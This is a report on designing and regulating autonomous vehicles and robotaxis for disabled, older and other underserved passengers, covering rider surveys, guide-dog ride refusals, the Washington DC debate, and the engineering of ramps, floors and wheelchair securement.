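# Inclusivity requirements for autonomous vehicles in design and regulation

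## What does proactive inclusivity mean for a vehicle that drives itself?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for at least part of a journey. Companies already run such cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The technology could let people who cannot drive because of blindness, epilepsy or old age go out alone whenever they like. But they will not benefit if they cannot book the car, find it at the kerb, get through its door or ride in it safely. Proactive inclusivity means making their needs design requirements from the start, instead of adapting the product afterwards.

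An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human, at least in some conditions. The UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) lists steering, accelerating, braking, and detecting and responding to objects and events as parts of that task. Engineers call the conditions in which the system can work its operational design domain. This domain may be small. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a feature designed for one neighbourhood in good weather.

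*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Up to Level 2, a human drives, with varying help from the car. Only Levels 3 to 5 involve an ADS. At Level 3, the system drives but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready, as long as the car stays inside its operational design domain. Level 5 would remove that limit.

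Only automation at Levels 4 and 5 is much use to someone who cannot drive. *Social inclusion & autonomous vehicles* (Lisinska, Malcolm and Kleinman, 2022) discusses automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature that the British government agreed in 2021 to allow on motorways at up to 37 miles per hour. The driver may stop watching the road but must be able to take back control within ten seconds, so people who are not allowed to drive get little or nothing from it. The report also notes a concern that six ascending levels suggest that each builds on the last, when it might be better to ask how the technology and the person divide control. For inclusion, the main question is whether anyone aboard has to be fit to drive.

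Most driverless cars open to the public are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers on request. The American company Waymo reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, according to the regulator's figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The rider downloads an app, hails a car and takes the one that comes.

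A disabled person who could afford to buy an automated car could pay a specialist to fit a ramp or a swivelling seat. A robotaxi passenger pays only a fare but cannot adapt the vehicle, so they can use the service only if the operator runs a car they can board.

### Accessibility, inclusivity and two ways of designing for them

Accessibility means that people with disabilities can use a vehicle or service on an equal basis with others. Inclusivity also covers people a service may exclude because of age, income, location or lack of a smartphone. A robotaxi with a wheelchair ramp could be accessible and still exclude a pensioner whose phone cannot run the app.

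The British government's Inclusive Transport Strategy, which Lisinska and colleagues quote, set out to move from "accessible transport" to "inclusive travel", a change close to the one from the reactive to the proactive model. The older approach altered existing infrastructure to suit disabled people, while the newer one was to identify the needs of disabled people and other groups by talking with them before anyone designed the service. A reactive firm builds for an assumed standard passenger, then adapts the result when people complain or the law requires it. A proactive firm writes other passengers' needs into the specification, alongside range and crash safety, before it settles the shape of the vehicle.

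One way of doing this is universal design, which means designing a single product that as many people as possible can use without special adaptation. *Advancing Autonomy for All*, a Royal College of Art thesis by Severs, develops one layout for a shared driverless vehicle that would serve a broad range of users, so that nobody would depend on a few specialised vehicles in the fleet. Features meant for disabled people often help others as well. Parents with pushchairs, for example, use dropped kerbs as much as wheelchair users do. But a single design may still need adjustable settings. In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026), simple explanations of what the car was doing improved the ride for people with and without visual impairments, but the paper advises letting users turn the sound off.

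Co-design gives the people concerned a say in decisions throughout the design, not only in a final test. In *Regulating Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Through a Lens of Inclusivity*, Marson, Dickinson and Ferris describe an ageing suit that Ford began work on in 1994. Its neck brace, stiffening gloves and distorting glasses let engineers feel something like an unfit 70-year-old. They credit the suit with changes to door size and with the development of reversing cameras. It did some good early on, but the method gives no say to people who actually have arthritis. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Accessibility Guidelines for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) go further, with a chapter on working in partnership with people with disability.

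### The charge that disabled people come last

*Driving Accessibility* (Barnes, Davis and Siegel, 2025) argues that the makers of automated vehicles still work reactively and that the needs of disabled people are "frequently an afterthought". It names three causes. Regulation is fragmented and does not make accessibility a core requirement. Manufacturers seldom work directly with disabled people, and so misjudge what they need. Research tends to cover either the barriers or the benefits of the technology, rarely both. The paper argues that readers need to know about both, because the barriers lack urgency for those who don't know what disabled people stand to gain, and the gains look trivial to those who don't know the barriers. It adds that SAE's levels of automation do not mention usability or accessibility, and proposes a Vehicle Accessibility Rating System that would score features on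 what disabled users report.

Barnes and colleagues argue from literature and policy and did not measure how companies design cars. The support for their diagnosis is uneven. It is strongest on the industry's habits, since most manufacturers that tried to build accessible vehicles gave up, citing cost and limited demand, and the surviving programmes mostly adapt existing models. The support is more mixed on research. *The impact of automated transport on disabled people* (Knightley, Holcombe and colleagues, 2024), a study by the British transport research company TRL and the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers, reviewed 70 sources. Visual impairment figured in 27 of them and physical impairment in 22, but cognitive disability in only six, deafness in three and epilepsy in one.

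Developers of self-driving cars considered blind people early, but wheelchair users much less. *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how Google invited Steve Mahan, a blind man who had run a centre for blind people, to be the first outside passenger in its self-driving car in 2012. In 2015, Mahan became the first person to ride in one on public roads with no safety driver. Kagan-Kans also notes that there is still no automated car on the market with built-in wheelchair access. One likely reason for the difference is that a driverless car can help blind passengers a great deal with few changes to its body, whereas a wheelchair user needs a different car.

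### What the driver does besides driving

Taxi and bus drivers do many jobs besides driving. *Automated Passenger Services* (Knightley and Avis, 2024), another TRL study, lists 66 of them on buses, coaches and private hire vehicles (pre-booked cars with drivers). The study, written for Britain's Department for Transport, drew on published research, two roundtables and ten interviews. Of the 66 jobs, 38 concern safety or physical access, and these are concentrated around boarding.

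The researchers then asked whether each job was technically possible with no driver or attendant aboard. They rated 24 jobs green (relatively easy), 21 yellow (possible with some difficulties), 15 orange (challenging) and six red (no solution yet does what the driver does). The table lists some of the jobs that matter most to disabled passengers.

| Driver's job | Rating | Possible replacement | What designers still have to solve |
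|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing that a passenger needs help to board | Green | The passenger registers the need in an app | People without smartphones; needs that vary from day to day |
| Lowering a ramp | Green | An automatic ramp | Breakdowns; bins and street furniture in the way |
| Answering questions | Green | A screen, a chatbot or a line to remote staff | Passengers who cannot see, hear or work the interface |
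| Fastening a wheelchair | Orange | A docking station with an automatic seat belt | Immature technology; confirming to the passenger that the chair is secure |
| Noticing a medical emergency | Orange | Cameras with AI software | Less visible emergencies; false alarms; privacy |
| Helping a passenger into the seat and stowing crutches | Red | None found | The whole job |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, as they acknowledge, and cover only technical feasibility, not cost or whether passengers would accept the substitute. Some of them look generous for robotaxis. Ramps are rated green because some vehicles already have automatic ones, but the researchers also report that these are prone to failure and less feasible on private hire vehicles, whose design would have to change. A robotaxi is much closer to a private hire car than to a bus. Securement, which means fastening the wheelchair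 to the vehicle and restraining its occupant so that both stay in place in a crash, is harder still and has its own engineering problems.

Without a driver, designers must specify how each of the driver's jobs will be done. A driver who cannot see the passenger gets out and calls a name. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that without this help, a passenger with a visual impairment may need a sound or a vibration to find the car and its door. Sometimes good design removes the job altogether. For example, a vehicle that puts out its ramp at every stop does not need to detect whether a wheelchair user is waiting. The Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services* (2025) already sets out what passengers need to cope with an emergency when there is no driver to take charge.

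Judgement is the hardest thing to write into a specification. Knightley and Avis consider a system that would refuse to open the doors to drunk or aggressive passengers. It might look for an unsteady gait and slurred speech, which are also signs of several disabilities, so a safety feature could lock out some of the people who most need the ride. A human driver can make the same mistake, but can listen to the passenger's explanation. For this reason, *When Stopping Fails* treats accessibility as a continuing exchange between passenger and vehicle, and criticises treating it as a matter of detection and route planning. Remote assistance, in which staff outside the vehicle can talk to passengers or help the vehicle, would supply part of that exchange, but not physical help such as lifting a passenger's crutches.

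### Why the early choices matter

Engineers can add a voice interface late in a car's development, but changing the floor height, door width or battery position at that stage is very expensive because they lay out the rest of the car around these features. Floor height determines how steep a ramp must be, and a person in a wheelchair cannot get in at all if the doorway is too small.

Electric cars show how adapting a vehicle after it is built may be getting harder. In 2023, the Motability Foundation, a British transport charity for disabled people, and the Energy Saving Trust found that the placement of the battery and charging socket was a key accessibility problem. Specialist firms commonly make wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs), which a person can enter and ride in while seated in a wheelchair, by lowering the floor of an ordinary car. In many electric models, the battery is under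 that floor. The same research found that these firms were unsure whether their products would work with carmakers' increasingly complex electronics.

Manufacturers are now making choices of this kind for purpose-built vehicles, which are designed from the start to be driverless and often have no steering wheel or pedals. American regulators began clearing the way for robotaxis without steering wheels in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Knightley and colleagues see an opportunity here, because a vehicle without a driver can be laid out around its passengers. But a company can also use the freed space for something else, and riders will then have that layout for as long as the platform is in use.

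The electric-vehicle charging industry is a warning for autonomous vehicles. It neglected accessibility, which led to expensive retrofitting that it could have avoided. For Motability's *Electric vehicle charging infrastructure for people living with disabilities*, researchers interviewed five market participants, most of whom said accessibility had never been on their agenda because there was no design standard and no push from government. Operators were not yet making money and could not afford to rebuild what they had installed. The companies that had made the most progress were linked to petrol stations, where the law already required reasonable adjustments for disabled customers on the forecourt.

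A British standard for accessible electric vehicle charging, PAS 1899, appeared only in October 2022 (BSI, *Accessible electric vehicle chargepoints*, 2025). Three years later Transport Focus, Britain's passenger watchdog, was still warning in *Plugging the gap* (2025) that some disabled people would be left behind. The parallel with robotaxis is loose in one respect, because a charging point stays in the ground for years, while an operator could in principle switch its fleet to a better vehicle sooner. The charging companies were not hostile to disabled drivers, but nobody had asked them to consider access while it was cheap to do so, and the late standard did not repair the damage by itself.

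### The case against early mandates

The law should not necessarily require full accessibility before any driverless car carries a passenger. The main objection is that such a rule could hold back a technology that already helps many disabled people. Kagan-Kans reports that several blind witnesses at a hearing in Washington, DC, in July 2026 asked for robotaxis as soon as possible. One, who has a guide dog, put the refusal rate from Uber and Lyft drivers at around 50 per cent. In a survey from 2023 and 2024, 73 per cent of ride-hailing users with guide dogs reported dropped trips. For these riders, the driver is often the obstacle. The American Foundation for the Blind found that 47 per cent of blind and low-vision respondents consider the development of automated vehicles "extremely important", against 12 per cent of sighted people. A robotaxi that can carry a wheelchair user would take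 a few years to design and build, and a strict rule would make blind riders wait as well.

Some wheelchair users at the same hearing wanted the companies kept out until they had accessible vehicles ready. They had seen Uber and Lyft enter the city without having to meet the accessibility quota that applies to its taxis, and had seen wheelchair-accessible taxi service decline over the following decade. They fear that a company allowed to launch without an accessible vehicle will feel little urgency about developing one.

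The two sides disagree about whether companies would build accessible vehicles later without a mandate. If they would, a strict early mandate makes blind riders wait several more years and does little for wheelchair users. If they would not, allowing the cars before they are wheelchair-accessible repeats what happened with the charging points. A deadline is one compromise, and *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes the revised Washington bill, which sets one for wheelchair-accessible automated vehicles. A firm can design proactively without settling this dispute by planning its next vehicle with wheelchair users while its current cars carry everyone who can board them. The later sections on law cover the evidence on what mandates, deadlines and delays have produced.

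## Which people are at risk of being poorly served?

The World Health Organization estimates that 1.3 billion people, about 16 per cent of the world's population, live with a disability, according to *Automated Vehicles and People Living with a Disability* (2025), a review of 66 papers. More than 25 million Americans report that a disability limits their travel. In Britain, the Department for Transport found that disabled adults make 28 per cent fewer journeys than other adults, and the Motability Foundation has put the gap as high as 38 per cent. Robotaxis could also serve some people without disabilities poorly, such as parents with a baby seat, people without a bank card and people who live outside the service area.

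Researchers can measure exclusion only where driverless vehicles already operate, so much of the evidence comes from asking people to imagine one and say what would go wrong. Their predictions are often well informed, because disabled passengers know exactly what a taxi driver does for them. Designers can still prevent these problems before they leave a passenger unable to get in.

### Who has ridden so far

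Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman (2026), in *Navigating Toward AI*, surveyed 1,735 American adults for the American Foundation for the Blind between July and October 2025, including 1,070 with a disability or chronic health condition. Only 165 of the whole sample had ridden in an automated vehicle. Just over half of those had taken a Waymo, and 41 per cent had been in a self-driving Tesla. Some of the Tesla riders were probably in privately owned cars with someone supervising at the wheel, so not every answer describes a driverless trip.

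The clearest gap concerns people with physical disabilities. Of the 159 in the sample, 43 per cent did not drive, yet only nine (6 per cent) had ridden in an automated vehicle, compared with 11 per cent of people with no disability. Nine riders are too few for a precise rate, but the low number fits the cars' design. They generally have no ramp or lift, little room for a large mobility aid, and no way for a passenger to secure a wheelchair alone. A ramp would not always be enough. One power-wheelchair user who had tried a demonstration vehicle said its ramp becomes steep and unsafe if it comes down on the road instead of the kerb.

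Of the 165 riders, 114 called the experience fully accessible. That figure overstates how accessible the cars are, because it leaves out everyone who could not get into one. Among the 35 blind and low-vision riders, only 49 per cent called it fully accessible, against 75 per cent of sighted riders. They had trouble finding the car, missed sound cues, and did not always have a safe place to get out. One rider had been dropped "nowhere near my actual destination" more times than they could count, and complaining had not helped. A sighted person who can walk well loses a few minutes after a drop-off like that, but a blind passenger may not know where they are, and someone who tires quickly may not be able to cover the distance.

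Even so, the blind and low-vision respondents were far more enthusiastic about automated vehicles than the sighted ones. Most of them had never ridden in one, so their enthusiasm mainly reflects hope, but blind and low-vision people who have ridden in one describe benefits. Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind told the July 2026 hearing in Washington, DC, that she "experienced freedom" on her first driverless ride, in Phoenix. Anna Zivarts, a low-vision writer whom Kagan-Kans quotes, had expected to dislike robotaxis, but she was won over by being in a car without having to explain to anybody where she was going.

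### Guide dogs and the drivers who refuse them

Autonomous vehicles appeal to some passengers partly because they have no human driver. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires ride-hailing services to accommodate service animals (DiCarlo, 2025, *DOJ lawsuit accuses Uber drivers of refusing rides to passengers*), but drivers often ignore it. Olivia Norman, a witness, estimated that drivers refused her around 50 per cent of the time, and a guide-dog user in Minnesota also gave an estimate in Audacy's *It really makes me feel dejected*. Both estimates are based on personal experience.

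Surveys allow a rough check on these estimates. Guide Dogs for the Blind, a Californian non-profit, surveyed 185 handlers in early 2023. The Seeing Eye, an American guide-dog organisation, published a survey of handlers in the United States and Canada in 2024. Kagan-Kans cites a third survey, which researchers ran online.

| Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|
| 185 handlers (Guide Dogs for the Blind) | 83% had been refused at least once |
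| Handlers who use ride-hailing (The Seeing Eye) | About 80% had been refused at least once; about 40% were refused at least a quarter of the time |
| Ride-hailing users with guide dogs (online survey) | 73% had had trips dropped |
| Olivia Norman, Washington, DC | Refused about half the time |
| A guide-dog user in Minnesota | Abandoned on more than a third of requests |

Most guide-dog users who hail rides have therefore met a refusal, but this doesn't show how often refusals happen. The Seeing Eye's figures suggest that about 40 per cent of handlers meet refusals at least a quarter of the time, which would leave 60 per cent who meet them less often or never. Norman's 50 per cent is believable, but it is probably worse than the typical handler's experience. The surveys also rely on the memories of people who chose to answer, and people with a grievance are more likely to reply. DiCarlo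 notes that respondents to the Guide Dogs for the Blind survey selected themselves. A count from the ride-hailing companies' trip records would be better.

Ride refusals change what blind people do, whatever the exact rate. In The Seeing Eye's survey, 45 per cent said they sometimes leave their guide dog at home because of refusals. The American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) reports that some handlers do not expect to replace their dog when it retires. The US Department of Justice sued Uber over refusals in 2025. Uber Canada's *What to know about Uber, CNIB, and Ride Refusals* calls them unacceptable.

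In the online survey, nearly half of the riders who used a cane or a sighted guide also reported dropped trips, so dogs are not the only cause. Stanley, who has a little vision, described hearing a car drive past her just before the app announced that it was looking for a new driver. Robotaxis have no driver who could refuse a rider because of a dog or a cane.

### What disabled people in Britain expect to lose

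The absence of a driver is also the main worry in the TRL study of automated transport. Knightley and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 28 people from disability organisations, technology firms and transport operators, ran three focus groups with 16 disabled people, and took two small groups to try actual vehicles. They also surveyed the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers' panel of disabled and older people, and received 808 complete responses in February and March 2024.

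The survey sample is not representative of disabled people in Britain. Among respondents, 92 per cent had a physical impairment and 46 per cent had a sensory one, compared with 72 per cent and 18 per cent of disabled people nationally. Few respondents were young adults. The panel's members had also signed up because they care about accessible products. The results are therefore a better guide to what goes wrong for people with physical and sensory impairments than to how many disabled people would use a driverless car.

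Forty per cent of respondents needed another person's help getting into or out of a vehicle or during the ride. For booking a shared vehicle, being able to speak to staff mattered more to them than an accessible website or app. Many saw no benefit in shared driverless vehicles, partly because drivers now provide so much of the help. One wanted a person to ring the doorbell, walk them to the vehicle and see them into the building at the other end.

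Most respondents in Knightley and colleagues' survey were open to riding in an automated vehicle but had conditions. 37 per cent were very willing to ride in a private one, and 20 per cent in a shared one. The gap almost disappears once those who were "somewhat willing" are included. Together, 77 per cent of men and 69 per cent of women would ride in a shared vehicle, compared with 81 per cent of men and 71 per cent of women in a private one.

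In one trial, ten disabled people rode an automated bus on its normal route between Edinburgh and Fife. A safety driver was steering by hand that day because of a system update, so the trial is more useful as evidence about staffing than about automation. The bus also carried a "captain", a second employee who sold tickets at the seats, put out the ramp and waited until everyone had sat down. Participants found this easier than an ordinary bus, where the driver is busy driving. They were much less happy with the bus itself, which had no next-stop announcements and no screen showing the route. Without the captain, deaf and blind participants could not have travelled alone.

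Several participants also valued the captain for protection. Passengers had harassed one of them over the space a mobility aid took up. Another had faced abuse for being transgender and feared being unable to fight off an attacker. The captain suggested panic buttons as a substitute for staff, but the group was not satisfied. One woman asked how long help would take to arrive and said she would feel safe only with staff at every stop.

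These fears concern buses and other vehicles shared with strangers. A robotaxi that carries one party at a time removes the risk of a threatening driver or fellow passenger, but it also removes anyone who could step in if somebody outside the car causes trouble or the passenger falls ill. One focus-group member pointed out that an unconscious person can't use an alarm button. The study did not measure harassment on driverless vehicles, so these fears are predictions based on real experiences of public transport.

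Some people prefer a car with no one else in it. One survey respondent's husband, who is autistic and has bipolar disorder, avoids public transport because he does not talk to people. The respondent wrote that a car with nobody to talk to was "his idea of heaven". American studies also find mixed views. *Automated Vehicles and People Living with a Disability* covers a survey of 222 disabled people in Austin and Houston, in which 74 per cent thought automated vehicles could help solve their transport problems, but half still wanted a human operator on board. However, an attendant costs money, and lower fares are one benefit disabled people hope for from removing the driver.

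### Interviews in California

Heuser (2024), in *Don't Keep Us Out of the Revolution!*, interviewed eight people soon after California let Waymo and Cruise charge for robotaxi rides across San Francisco at any hour. Seven represented disability organisations, and the eighth was a power-wheelchair user who had advised an automated-vehicle company on securing wheelchairs. Five of the eight had a disability, and three had ridden in a robotaxi.

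Five of the interviewees' organisations had held events sponsored by an automated-vehicle company, and three interviewees sat on a company's accessibility committee. Heuser kept the answers confidential so that people could speak freely. She suggests that these ties may explain why some interviewees were certain that accessible robotaxis would come, while others doubted they would come without government standards.

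The interviewees agreed that current robotaxis suit some disabled people and not others. The head of a national blind organisation thought the technology was good enough for people with some sight but not for those with none. Another interviewee said that people with physical and mobility disabilities were "totally left behind". A third took a Waymo with family to San Francisco's Chinatown, but the car stopped about a third of a mile short because of police activity, and the interviewee could not walk the rest of the way.

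The interviews are most useful on intellectual and developmental disabilities, which researchers have largely neglected. One interviewee, who helps run an organisation for adults with these disabilities, said clients had jumped out of an Uber because the driver asked questions they did not understand. A voice from a robotaxi's support centre could have the same effect. Many of these clients could not give support staff the information they needed, and a passenger who does not speak, or who is having a seizure, may have no way to call for help. The interviewee had suggested to Waymo that it be able to add a carer or support worker to the call, but Waymo had not acted on this by the time of the interview.

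*Automated Vehicles and People Living with a Disability* describes a study in which older adults with mild to moderate cognitive impairment were concerned about the lack of human help, and memory problems made finding their way especially hard. By contrast, seizures can stop a person with epilepsy from driving without making it hard to get into a car or use an app. The epilepsy organisation in Heuser's study worried more that regulation would slow the companies down.

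### Phones, bank cards, fares and languages

During the interview, the organiser who works with intellectually disabled adults checked Waymo's app and found that the trip home from the office would cost about $25. The organiser thought 90 per cent of the people the group serves could not afford that for a one-way ride. This is one person's estimate, but disabled people have higher rates of poverty than others, and often higher expenses. Riders also need a smartphone, a debit or credit card and a bank account, and many of the people the group serves have none of these.

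Heydarian and colleagues asked their 165 riders the same question and got less drastic answers. Of these riders, 36 per cent could afford an automated vehicle whenever they wanted one, 45 per cent could afford one every so often, and 18 per cent could not afford to ride again. The share who could not afford to ride again was 22 per cent among disabled riders and 14 per cent among the rest. The sample was unusually advantaged, with 72 per cent holding at least a bachelor's degree, so affordability is probably worse for disabled people in general. Some riders complained that robotaxis cost more than they should, and one said that fares in San Francisco were set for tourists. Several of Heuser's interviewees argued that a ride with no driver to pay should cost less than Uber or Lyft.

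A smartphone requirement also excludes people who own one but cannot use the service through it. A respondent to the British survey described deafblind people as "Internet disabled" because the equipment they need is so expensive. Booking by telephone would help some of them, as well as people without a smartphone.

Language barriers can also exclude people. AARP, the American organisation for older people, lists them alongside smartphone access and online payment in its 2021 framework for older adults' mobility. A passenger who shares no language with a human driver can still point at a map, but one who cannot follow a spoken safety instruction in a driverless car has fewer ways to work out what to do. Software can also do better than most drivers, by switching languages or connecting the passenger to an interpreter, including one who uses American Sign Language. Whether robotaxis lose or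 gain riders this way depends on which languages the companies support.

### Older people and children

Hong's 2023 thesis, *Age-Inclusive Design Framework for On-Demand, Shared Autonomous Vehicles*, considers both young and old people. Americans aged 65 to 74 make 86 per cent of their trips by driving or being driven, and 1 per cent by public transport. Many live in suburbs where people who stop driving have few other ways to get around. Studies have linked giving up driving to fewer activities outside the home, fewer friends and depression, although later research finds the effects more mixed. Older drivers are only slightly more likely than younger adults to cause a crash, but far more likely to die in one. Self-driving cars could let them stop driving and still get around.

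The United States also has about 48 million children under 12, who depend on adults to take them places. A parent with a baby has to bring a child seat, fit it correctly at the kerb and find space for the pushchair, all without a driver's help. Older children might ride alone, but only where the rules on unaccompanied minors allow it.

Hong interviewed 20 people by video between November 2022 and March 2023, showing them pictures of possible driverless interiors. Each person, or someone in their household, had used a mobility aid, pushchair or similar device in the past year. The interviews covered ten points of contact with the vehicle during a journey, and the main themes began to repeat after the thirteenth or fourteenth person. Hong also interviewed 24 people from industry and government, watched passengers, and examined walkers, wheelchairs, pushchairs and child seats. The research included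 nine robotaxi rides in Las Vegas with safety operators aboard.

Hong focused on space, starting from the hypothesis that people would seldom use a robotaxi if they were limited to the room of their own seat, because they travel with luggage or a mobility aid. Designing for age therefore involves the vehicle's layout as well as its screens and buttons. A purpose-built vehicle with seats facing each other may look roomy in a picture but have nowhere to secure a walker or a pushchair while moving.

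The sample limits how far the results generalize. Participants came mainly from New England, 16 of the 20 drove at least three times a week, and at least two found it hard to imagine the vehicle from a picture. Most might need a robotaxi one day but did not need one yet. Companies have better evidence from sensors and from riding along with passengers, but Hong found that they had published little of this work on age, so exclusion by age is still mostly predicted rather than observed.

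### Living outside the zone

Exclusion by location is the easiest kind to verify, because an app will not send a car outside its operator's service area. In September 2026, Waymo served 14 cities, which left out most of the country. Hong expected driverless services to start in convenient test areas, then move to large cities, and reach suburbs only later. That order would serve older Americans poorly, because most of them live in suburban or rural areas.

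The service boundary matters more to people who cannot drive, because drivers outside the zone still have their cars. In the survey by Heydarian and colleagues, 44 per cent of disabled people were non-drivers, compared with 9 per cent of people without disabilities. Rural non-drivers also have fewer buses to fall back on, and would benefit most from a door-to-door vehicle. Within a city, an operator might serve richer districts better than poorer ones. Some rules are meant to prevent this, but it remains a prediction until someone compares waiting times by neighbourhood.

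### When one group's gain delays another's

At the Washington hearing, several blind witnesses wanted robotaxis soon, while some wheelchair users wanted the city to keep the vehicles out until people in wheelchairs could board. About 87,000 city residents have a disability, including 17,000 with a vision disability, according to the American Foundation for the Blind. The foundation wanted the city to encourage robotaxis while requiring accessible apps, controls and emergency exits, along with a growing number of wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

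On 12 November 2026, a Washington, DC council committee voted down a bill that would have allowed driverless taxis, according to *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026). Guide-dog users must therefore keep relying on human drivers. Wheelchair users avoided a launch that would have excluded them, but they are no closer to having a car they can board.

Type of disability does not always predict whether a person supports regulation. The strongest opponent of regulation among Heuser's interviewees was a quadriplegic wheelchair user, who thought able-bodied lawmakers were overprotective and who trusted companies to recognize that serving disabled customers could be profitable. Another wheelchair user, the one who had worked for an automated-vehicle company, wanted government rules because people with the most severe disabilities have the fewest alternatives and are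 the hardest to design for.

One of Heuser's interviewees feared that robotaxis would draw passengers away from buses and trains, which more disabled people can use. In the survey by Heydarian and colleagues, 92 per cent of disabled respondents called good public transport "extremely important", while 22 per cent said the same of developing automated vehicles. Blind respondents were the group most enthusiastic about automated vehicles, and almost all of them also wanted better buses and trains.

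## Why is it hard to carry wheelchair users without a driver?

*Development of an Automated Wheelchair Tiedown Restraint System* (Klinich, Manary and colleagues, 2022) estimates that about five million Americans use a wheelchair or mobility scooter. The usual safety advice is to move into an ordinary car seat if possible, because carmakers design the belts and airbags around it. For those who cannot, the wheelchair has to serve as the car seat, even in a crash. Without a driver, either the passenger or a machine has to lower the ramp, fasten the wheelchair and fit the belt.

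### How long a ramp has to be

A ramp with a slope of 1:12 must be about twelve times as long as the height it climbs. In *Designing Autonomy for All*, a design document that accompanies the Royal College of Art thesis, Severs calculates the ramp length for a shuttle with its floor 380 mm above the road. From a 125 mm kerb, the ramp climbs 255 mm, so it needs to be 255 × 12 = 3,060 mm long, or about three metres. The shuttle is only 2.1 metres wide, so a ramp that long will not slide away under the floor. Many pavements have no room for it either, let alone for a wheelchair lining up at the far end.

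Steeper ramps are shorter but harder to climb. British rules for buses let a ramp meet the ground at up to 7 degrees, or roughly 1:8. Severs built a mock-up to that standard, and a wheelchair user in one workshop could not get up the ramp without help. A bus driver can push the wheelchair, but a driverless vehicle needs a ramp that wheelchair users can climb alone, so Severs set the limit at 1:12.

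The Code of Federal Regulations' *Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) Accessibility Specifications for Transportation Vehicles* (1991) sets the American limits for buses and vans that have to be accessible by law. A ramp must be 30 inches (76 cm) wide, and unless it is very short it must hold 600 pounds (272 kg), wheelchair and occupant together, with a threefold safety margin. It may be as steep as 1:8 if the vehicle's floor is between six and nine inches above a six-inch kerb, but no steeper than 1:12 if the floor is higher. Severs's 380 mm floor only just qualifies for 1:8, which gives a ramp of about 1.8 metres. A floor two millimetres higher would need a ramp nearly 2.8 metres long.

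All of this assumes that the vehicle reaches the kerb. If a parked van keeps it in the road, the 1.8-metre ramp drops 380 mm to the tarmac, a slope of roughly 1:5. That would be legal in the United States, where the limit at road level is 1:4, but it is much steeper than the ramp that the wheelchair user in Severs's workshop could not manage. The driving software therefore has to account for the ramp when choosing where to stop. A lift avoids the slope, but the federal specifications are written for an operator who keeps a hand on the control while the platform moves.

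### Batteries under the floor

A battery under the passengers' feet thickens the structure there and raises the vehicle's floor, so the wheelchair ramp must be longer. The battery also takes up space where the ramp could be stored. *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that this is a growing problem as robotaxi companies switch to fully electric cars.

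Engineers can put the battery somewhere other than under the floor. Holon's Mover, a driverless shuttle, has its batteries at the ends, around the seats, and its floor is 270 mm above the road. The floor of Steel E-Motive's SEM1, a concept vehicle with the battery underneath, is 392 mm above the road.

Wheel size also affects the height of the floor. To fit more people into a short shuttle, designers put seats over the wheels. A 650 mm wheel, 100 mm of room for the suspension to move and 5 mm of metal put the seat 755 mm above the road. A comfortable seat is about 375 mm above the floor, so Severs calculates a floor height of 380 mm. Smaller wheels would lower the floor, but two vehicle layout engineers told Severs that designers often choose wheel size for looks.

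Severs proposes a vehicle with air suspension that lowers the body by 220 mm once it has parked with its wheels straight, leaving a 20 mm gap above the road. The table gives the length of a 1:12 ramp for each design.

| Design | Floor height | Ramp to a 125 mm kerb | Ramp to the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel E-Motive SEM1 | 392 mm | 3.2 m | 4.7 m |
| Severs's shuttle, standing | 380 mm | 3.1 m | 4.6 m |
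| Holon Mover | 270 mm | 1.7 m | 3.2 m |
| Severs's shuttle, kneeling | 160 mm | 0.4 m | 1.9 m |

The kneeling shuttle is the only design whose ramp to the road would fit within the vehicle's width. Buses already kneel, and so did the wheelchair-accessible robotaxi designed by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. The suspension on Severs's version has to move further, about 310 mm in all. Both engineers thought the idea feasible in principle, but Severs does not know whether anyone makes suspension parts that can move that far.

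### Through the door and into the space

People sit higher in a wheelchair than in a car seat. In vehicles up to 22 feet long, American specifications require 56 inches (1.42 metres) between the ramp and the top of the doorway, and the same headroom all the way to the wheelchair space. Firms that adapt ordinary vehicles commonly raise the cabin by 200 to 250 mm.

A wheelchair space must be at least 30 by 48 inches (76 by 122 cm) in the United States and 75 by 130 cm on British buses. Using a web-based tool built from measurements of real wheelchairs, Severs found that the British space would hold only 72 per cent of them. To hold every chair in that sample, it would have to be 101 by 171 cm.

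Wheelchair users also need room to turn. The largest of those chairs needs a circle 1,986 mm across to turn on the spot, but the inside of Severs's shuttle is 1,900 mm wide. In practice, people shuffle forwards and back, which takes up length instead of width. Klinich and colleagues asked volunteers to manoeuvre into a wheelchair space with 60 inches of length available. The volunteers used the full length in 71 per cent of trials with a manual chair and 78 per cent with a power chair. They stayed within the 48-inch minimum in fewer than one trial in ten.

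### Why four straps need a second person

The most common way to hold a passenger's wheelchair in place is the four-point tiedown. Someone hooks four straps, anchored to the vehicle floor, onto the chair and pulls them tight. The method suits almost any wheelchair and has a good record in real crashes. But few wheelchair users can do this from their chair, because the hooks attach low on its front and back. Most also need help to thread the seat belt around the armrests and wheels, so a stranger has to lean over and touch them.

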